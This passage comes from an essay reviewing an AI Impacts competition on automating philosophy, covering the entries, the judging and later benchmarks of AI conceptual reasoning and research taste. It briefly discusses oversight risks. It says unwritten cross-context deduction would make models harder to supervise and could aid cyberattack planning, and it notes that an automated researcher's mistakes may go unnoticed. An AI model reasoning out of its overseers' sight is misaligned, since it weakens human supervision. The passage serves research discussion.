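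On the science questions, GPT-4o told flawed solutions from correct ones about as well as Claude Opus 4, but it was worse at identifying the flaw. A debater or judge with this weakness could reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason, and people who looked only at its verdicts would not notice.

None of this answers Nguyen's objection. The team tested existing models but did not train one on errors from some fields to see whether it improved in others. The collection also contains no philosophy. Saad liked the proposal partly because philosophers could already help build such datasets, and this would be a good place for them to start.

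### Deduction across contexts

Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel identified one skill that they think LLMs need to do philosophy well. In the summary AI Impacts published, they call it cross-context deduction, which roughly means drawing a conclusion that must follow from premises the reasoner has encountered in different places.

Suppose you read in a book about memory that someone who loses every memory is no longer the same person, and in a book about law that it is always wrong to punish one person for another's crime. If you accept both claims, you have to accept that it is wrong to punish a criminal who has lost every memory. The conclusion appears in neither book, and you might hold both views for years without noticing it.

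Popper and von Stengel think this is probably the hardest kind of inference for LLMs, and they propose benchmarks to measure it and training methods that might improve it. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, gives an example of a test for a closely related skill. The tester asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and the model has to answer without writing out any reasoning. It has to combine two facts that the question doesn't state, her birth year and the winner of that year's prize.

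David Manley had three objections. The first is that Popper and von Stengel use "deduction" both for reasoning from the general to the particular and for reasoning in which the premises guarantee the conclusion, but "Socrates is human, therefore something is human" is deduction only in the second sense.

Manley also saw no reason to think that philosophy is especially deductive. Philosophers can usually put the same argument in deductive or non-deductive form. For example, the premise that every animal that protects an injury feels pain is doubtful, but if it is true and fish protect their injuries, it follows that fish feel pain. The premise that most such animals feel pain is safer, but it makes the conclusion only probable.

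The third objection is that "context" seems to mean a subject or a source of information for people, but for an LLM it means the text the model is processing. Philosophers may often combine ideas from different subjects, but an LLM can do this when all the ideas are in one text. So even if combining subjects is important in human philosophy, it does not follow that LLMs need the particular skill that Popper and von Stengel want to train.

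Nguyen liked the method of picking out a well-defined skill and asking how to improve it, but guessed that success here would advance dangerous capabilities more than the benefit to philosophy could justify. That seems plausible, especially if Manley is right that the skill has no special connection with philosophy. A system good at combining scattered facts could use that ability to plan a cyberattack. It would also be harder to supervise if it combined them without writing down its steps, which goes against Delaney's case for legible reasoning.

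### Tools for human thinkers

Several runners-up want AI to help people think, which does not require the AI itself to be wise. Richard Yetter Chappell proposes a "PhilMap", on which an AI system would place every paper in PhilPapers, a large philosophy database, according to what it contributes and which papers it cites. Readers could see the main disagreements and unanswered objections.

Chappell hopes the map would also change what philosophers write. They now have to get papers past referees, which does not always mean saying something useful. With a map, the profession could credit people who fill a real gap or open up a new line of argument. Chappell would combine this with a system in which philosophers publish their work before reviewers assess it.

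Maximilian Noichl built a small version of such a map and explains how it works in *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*. Noichl collected open-access papers on the philosophy of AI, added articles mentioning AI or machine learning from ten respected philosophy journals, and removed unusable texts, which left 1,025 papers.

A language model called GLiNER first listed possible philosophical positions in each paper. GPT-4o then used these lists to extract the positions more carefully. For each one it recorded a name, a definition, the passage where the author took a view, and a number from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). This produced 6,059 distinct positions. Noichl's program linked papers that were about similar things or took similar views, and placed linked papers close together on a map.

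The resulting map looks sensible. Papers on the philosophy of mind, the moral status of AI, and AI's effects on society ended up in separate areas. The map also separated papers for and against the Chinese room argument, which imagines a person who speaks no Chinese following rules for answering messages in Chinese. The argument is meant to show that a computer could follow a program without understanding anything.

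Noichl doesn't report how often GPT-4o got an author's view right. The number of positions also seems high. It comes to about six distinct positions per paper, although papers on the same subject ought to discuss many of the same ones, so the system may have counted some positions several times under different names. Such mistakes would matter little to a student who wants an overview, but a lot if universities used the map to decide who deserved credit, as Chappell suggests. The pilot also doesn't show which objections remain unanswered, which is the most useful thing Chappell wants from a map.

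Nguyen liked both projects but thought Chappell's was not the most relevant to making advanced AI go well. Saad was encouraged that Noichl had actually automated something philosophical.

Paal Kvarberg proposes mapping people's beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows how the probability of each claim depends on the others. AI would help build and update the network, and people could use it to check how well the evidence supports the premises behind an important decision. Nguyen praised Kvarberg for having already built and experimented with prototypes, but doubted that the tool would have a large effect.

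Ashwin Acharya and Michaelah Gertz-Billingsley want institutions that advise governments, such as the research organisation RAND, to develop AI systems that answer both the questions officials ask and the ones they should have asked. The systems would begin by summarising experts' views and might eventually do most of the expert discussion themselves. Nguyen agreed that governments should adopt such tools but found the proposal neither very new nor concrete enough to make the job much easier.

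### Machines that do the thinking

Jordan Arel proposes an organisation for researching existential risk in which people and LLMs would work through set sequences of steps. The organisation would automate more of the steps as the models improved. Most of the reasoning would be in ordinary language, so people could follow it fairly easily. Nguyen thought the proposal was reasonable but vague.

Jimmy Alfonso Licon argues that philosophers who care about finding deep truths should help to build artificial philosophers, because these will eventually be better at this than humans. The argument appeals only to philosophers who mainly want answers, and many may care just as much about understanding a problem for themselves.

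Noichl was more sceptical in 2024. When Noichl had LLMs debate philosophy, they mostly repeated commonplaces. Noichl also complained that they could not reliably say which European countries begin with Q. A few weeks later, OpenAI's o1-preview checked the essay for typos and pointed out that no such country exists. Noichl kept the example, mentioned the correction in a footnote, and still thought the main argument was right.

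Researchers have since begun to build what Licon had in mind. Takeshita and Matsuda's *AI哲学者* ("AI philosopher") describes a system that analyses a philosophy paper, comes up with an idea and writes a commentary. LLMs graded the commentaries as reaching a certain standard of consistency and structure. This falls short of Licon's hopes, since a commentary can be consistent and well organised without containing anything true or new.

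Jacob Sparks argues that an AI that is both generally intelligent and good would have to make real moral judgements, which involves stepping back from its own motives and questioning them. Sparks sees some promise in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, but thinks researchers would have to rethink basic ideas such as reward and value. Nguyen liked the account of morality but strongly disagreed with the draft's reasons for preferring reinforcement learning to fine-tuning on examples. Sparks later changed how the essay presented those reasons.

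Maria Avramidou asks whether an AI system's values would stay the same over time. Avramidou uses examples from evolution to argue against the view that competition will inevitably favour selfish AI systems, as natural selection is supposed to favour selfish animals. Nguyen agreed that changes in AI systems' values were a neglected problem but thought Avramidou had not shown that the examples apply to AI. Developers choose what to train a system for, so selection may work quite differently during training than when companies compete to sell the system.

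## How the entries were judged and what followed

The organisers had planned to finish a shortlist within two weeks of the July 2024 deadline and contact the winners within four. Winners would then have two weeks to publish their work. On that timetable the results could have come out in late August, but they appeared about two months later. By then Wei Dai had withdrawn as a judge, leaving four. Bradford Saad took no part in the decision on Maria Avramidou's essay because they had worked together on related research.

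### Changing the prizes

The judges agreed more easily on the best four entries than on their order, so the organisers set aside $20,000 for those four and divided it according to the judges' average view. The other $5,000 went to ten runners-up instead of the planned four, because the judges thought a good number of entries could deserve a prize.

Linh Chi Nguyen's comments suggest why the order was hard to settle. Nguyen trusted Rudolf Laine's essay because Laine answered or at least acknowledged almost every objection that came to mind, but found no big original idea in it. Thane Ruthenis's ideas might matter a lot if true, but Ruthenis often stated them without arguing for them. Which essay is better depends on whether you care more about rigour or ideas.

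The organisers also dropped the $2,000 prizes for the best entry in each of the four groups of questions. Many entries belonged to several groups, and different people would have sorted them differently. AI Impacts explained in a footnote that the new prizes should reflect the judges' views, keep the same total, come in fairly simple amounts and spread the money about as evenly as before. The spread stayed similar, with the four largest prizes totalling $20,000, compared with $19,000 under the old schedule.

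The organisers also wanted to keep any promise that entrants might reasonably have relied on, such as at least $2,000 for the best entry in a group. They kept that promise. The top four entries together covered all four groups, so the best entry in each group was among them and won at least $3,000.

Cotton-Barratt's original rules excluded the top two entries from the group prizes, so six entries would have won $2,000 or more. Only four did, so at least two entrants got $500 or less instead of $2,000. The best entry also won $3,000 less than the announced first prize. The announcement did allow the judges to split prizes when entries tied, though disagreement among the judges about the order isn't quite the same as a tie.

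### Criticism and revision

AI Impacts published the judges' criticism next to their praise, which is unusual for a prize announcement. The organisers called this an essential part of the competition and hoped it would help people work out what makes research in this area valuable.

Nguyen commented on all fourteen winning entries, Saad on seven and David Manley on three, while Andreas Stuhlmüller gave only general remarks at the end. Six of the runners-up have comments from Nguyen alone, and another judge might have disagreed with them.

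The winners saw the feedback before the announcement and had a chance to revise their essays. Nguyen had found Laine's original essay poorly integrated and hard to remember. Laine was grateful for "many pages of thoughtful, probing questions", made several changes and additions, and split the essay into three parts. Laine thought the revisions improved it a lot, but wished there had been time to do more with the feedback. Nguyen had also criticised Gabriel Recchia for saying too little about what a dataset should contain, and Recchia added more ideas about that.

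Most of the published comments are about drafts, so readers have to check a criticism against the final essay to see whether it still holds. Editor's notes mention some of the changes, but the editor who wrote the note on Ruthenis's essay didn't know how far the judges would still object.

### What the judges concluded

Saad had expected big theoretical insights about automating philosophy to be extremely hard to reach, and reading the entries made him more confident of this. He became more hopeful about narrower theories and practical work. He had been somewhat sceptical about research on automating wisdom, but ended up thinking it deserved more effort than it was getting.

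Laine and Ruthenis won $13,000 of the $25,000 in prize money for broad theories, even though this was not the kind of work the judges most wanted to see next. Nguyen also had reservations about such work because it takes a long time to have any practical effect. The judging criteria help explain the result, since they rewarded good analysis and valuable new ideas, which a broad theory can have.

Saad would leave the foundations to senior philosophers with experience in several areas, working with AI researchers, and gave David Chalmers, Alan Hájek and Timothy Williamson as examples. He thought other people could make progress without any theoretical breakthrough, and suggested that they:

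- use existing AI tools to help people reason about philosophy;
- build datasets and tests of philosophical reasoning in AI systems;
- use automation to improve the flow of information in academic philosophy;
- run experiments on how well existing AI systems do philosophy;
- build small demonstrations of philosophical mistakes that could be catastrophic in a more powerful system.

Manley distinguished AI that improves human thinking from AI that is wise itself or reaches philosophical conclusions for people. He was impressed by how varied and practical the proposals for improving human thinking were. The essays also made him more optimistic that people could build wise AI, but less sure that they should. If an AI system became very good at philosophy, people would probably want to inspect its whole chain of reasoning, as Oscar Delaney had argued. The easier that reasoning was to follow, the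 more the system would also improve human thinking.

Manley considered alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, the most pressing problem that AI could help with. He guessed that tools for human reasoning could be quite useful for alignment, but doubted that making AI wise or good at philosophy would be a useful step towards it. He thought systems trained to reason carefully and legibly about human values might be an exception.

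Later work gives this view some support. In 2026 Anthropic described AI agents that try to fix one measurable fault in a model at a time. An agent searches the literature, proposes a method, trains the model for about half an hour, checks the result against safety benchmarks, and then tries again. The agent doesn't need to be wise, because the benchmarks are enough to tell whether a method worked. Anthropic considers this work comparatively safe to automate for the same reason, whereas people might not notice an automated researcher's mistakes on tasks that are hard to supervise. But alignment also includes questions that nobody has a benchmark for, such as what a future system is likely to do, and avoiding philosophical AI doesn't make those questions easier.

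Stuhlmüller's reaction was "Wow, this area really needs a lot of work". He wanted work that improves people's understanding of the relevant concepts, is soundly reasoned, and is concrete and connected to experiments, observations or working systems. He estimated that the essays averaged one to one and a half of these three features. He didn't think the subject itself caused the shortfall, because different essays had different features. Anyone looking for a project could therefore take one of the essays and add what it lacked, such as an experiment for Ruthenis's theory or an explanation of how Recchia's datasets relate to wisdom.

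He also said that none of the essays seemed to directly address many of the excellent questions in the announcement, especially those about thinking ahead and about ecosystems, the institutions that might do this work. This is compatible with the organisers' remark that the top four entries covered all four groups, because an essay can belong to a group without answering the questions listed under it. Ruthenis, for instance, offered the definition of philosophy partly to get more people working on it. That aim concerns the ecosystem, but it does not answer the listed question of which incentives might draw institutions towards related but less important problems.

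### Tests of philosophical reasoning

Tests have made some of the clearest progress of the items on Saad's list. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three of them. It defines conceptual reasoning as reasoning about questions that have little evidence and no answer anyone can practically check, so people must rely heavily on argument. This is very close to what the competition's organisers meant by philosophy. Chi Nguyen, a co-author of the paper, appears to be the competition judge.

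A collection of 1,461 arguments against 560 short texts, each defending a position, carries 60% of the index's weight. The model rates each argument, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match those of human experts. The model can be scored this way even though nobody can look up the answers to philosophical questions, because people can often agree that an argument is bad while disagreeing about its conclusion.

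The test depends on the experts who rated the arguments. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of them, and many have no other rating. Where several people rated the same argument, they agreed with each other much more than with the models, so the ratings aren't just one person's taste. A model could still lose points for a good judgement that this small group of researchers doesn't share.

The next part, worth 20%, tests consistency. Suppose a model assigns a 30% chance to fish being conscious, and another copy assigns a 40% chance to fish and insects both being conscious. These answers can't both be right, because fish must be conscious if fish and insects both are. Frequent contradictions like this show that a model is reasoning badly, but its answers could be consistent and still be false.

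The remaining 20% comes from 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has predicted the model's behaviour or the model is dealing with near copies of itself. In the best-known problem of this type, Newcomb's problem, you can take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to leave the open box. Taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever the predictor did, but people who take only the closed box usually end up much richer.

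Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, answered 98% of these questions correctly. Random guessing would score 40%, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. The score covers only questions with correct answers. Another 130 questions ask about the models' attitudes, such as whether they would take one box or two, and are not scored because theorists disagree about them. The organisers' worry about acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without any contact, concerns these attitudes, since a model could understand every theory of rational choice and still act on the wrong one.

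In August 2026, the best model on the whole index was Claude Opus 5, which scored 73.6. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. Cooper and colleagues put the highest achievable score at about 91, because even expert ratings are noisy. They hope that improving this ability will help people reduce the risks from AI, since much of that work is conceptual. They are therefore more hopeful than Manley about AI that is good at philosophy.

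### Choosing what to work on

A related skill is judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from one to five. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were very confident.

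The best model, Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result could be luck. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

These results don't prove that the models have poor judgement, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. A LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Fable 5 also did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals came from different research questions. When both proposals came from the same question, the models may have given too much weight to how well each one answered it.

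AI systems have done much better when they could see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model designed an experiment, a separate AI agent ran it, and the model used the result to design the next one. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing power as the best human expert to reach the same score, although the uncertainty is large. The models and tasks differ from those in *TASTE*, so feedback may not explain the whole difference in performance. But the difference fits the competition's concern that AI would improve more slowly at the kinds of thinking whose results take a long time to appear.

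Zvi Mowshowitz's review *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports a similar gap in everyday use. It describes GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, as very intelligent and very unwise, because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. The review was not a controlled test. The fault resembles the organisers' example of a clever plan that loses sight of its purpose, but a model could understand its instructions perfectly and still give terrible advice about whether to carry them out.

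### A contest for AI philosophers

The 2024 competition asked for essays about how AI might do philosophy. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, two philosophers, Goodsell and Thornley (2026), instead invited people to submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic, written mainly by AI with some human guidance. The prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The deadline was 31 October 2026, and they will announce the results at the end of January 2027.

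The judges include Chalmers, one of the philosophers Saad had hoped would do foundational research on the subject, although judging essays is a much smaller commitment. Entrants have to explain how they produced their essays. This matters because a person who generates a thousand essays and submits the best one has contributed a good deal of philosophical judgement. Since every entry has to be mainly the work of AI, the contest won't directly compare AI with human philosophers, but it should show whether experts think AI's best work is any good.

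If they do, journals will have to decide whether to publish such work. In *Publishing Robots*, Eva, Hadsell and Huitt argue that they should, if at least one human sponsors each manuscript. They reject the objections that this would ruin the academic job market and discourage people from doing philosophy.

### The competition's influence

AI Impacts wrote that the competition's greatest success would be to spark further thought and help new fields develop a little earlier. The clearest example of this is Chris Leong, who commented on the results to announce an AI Safety Camp project, which Leong described as related to the winning essays. Leong later shared the competition's announcement again on LessWrong so that it wouldn't be forgotten.

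Recchia's later collection of flawed arguments is a less certain case. The final version of the prize essay already linked to a practical project for building datasets, so the work may well have gone ahead without a prize. Cooper and colleagues, Baig and colleagues, and Goodsell and Thornley don't mention the competition when they introduce their projects. Nguyen's part in the index links it to the competition, but Nguyen was already thinking about AI systems' philosophical abilities before judging the essays.
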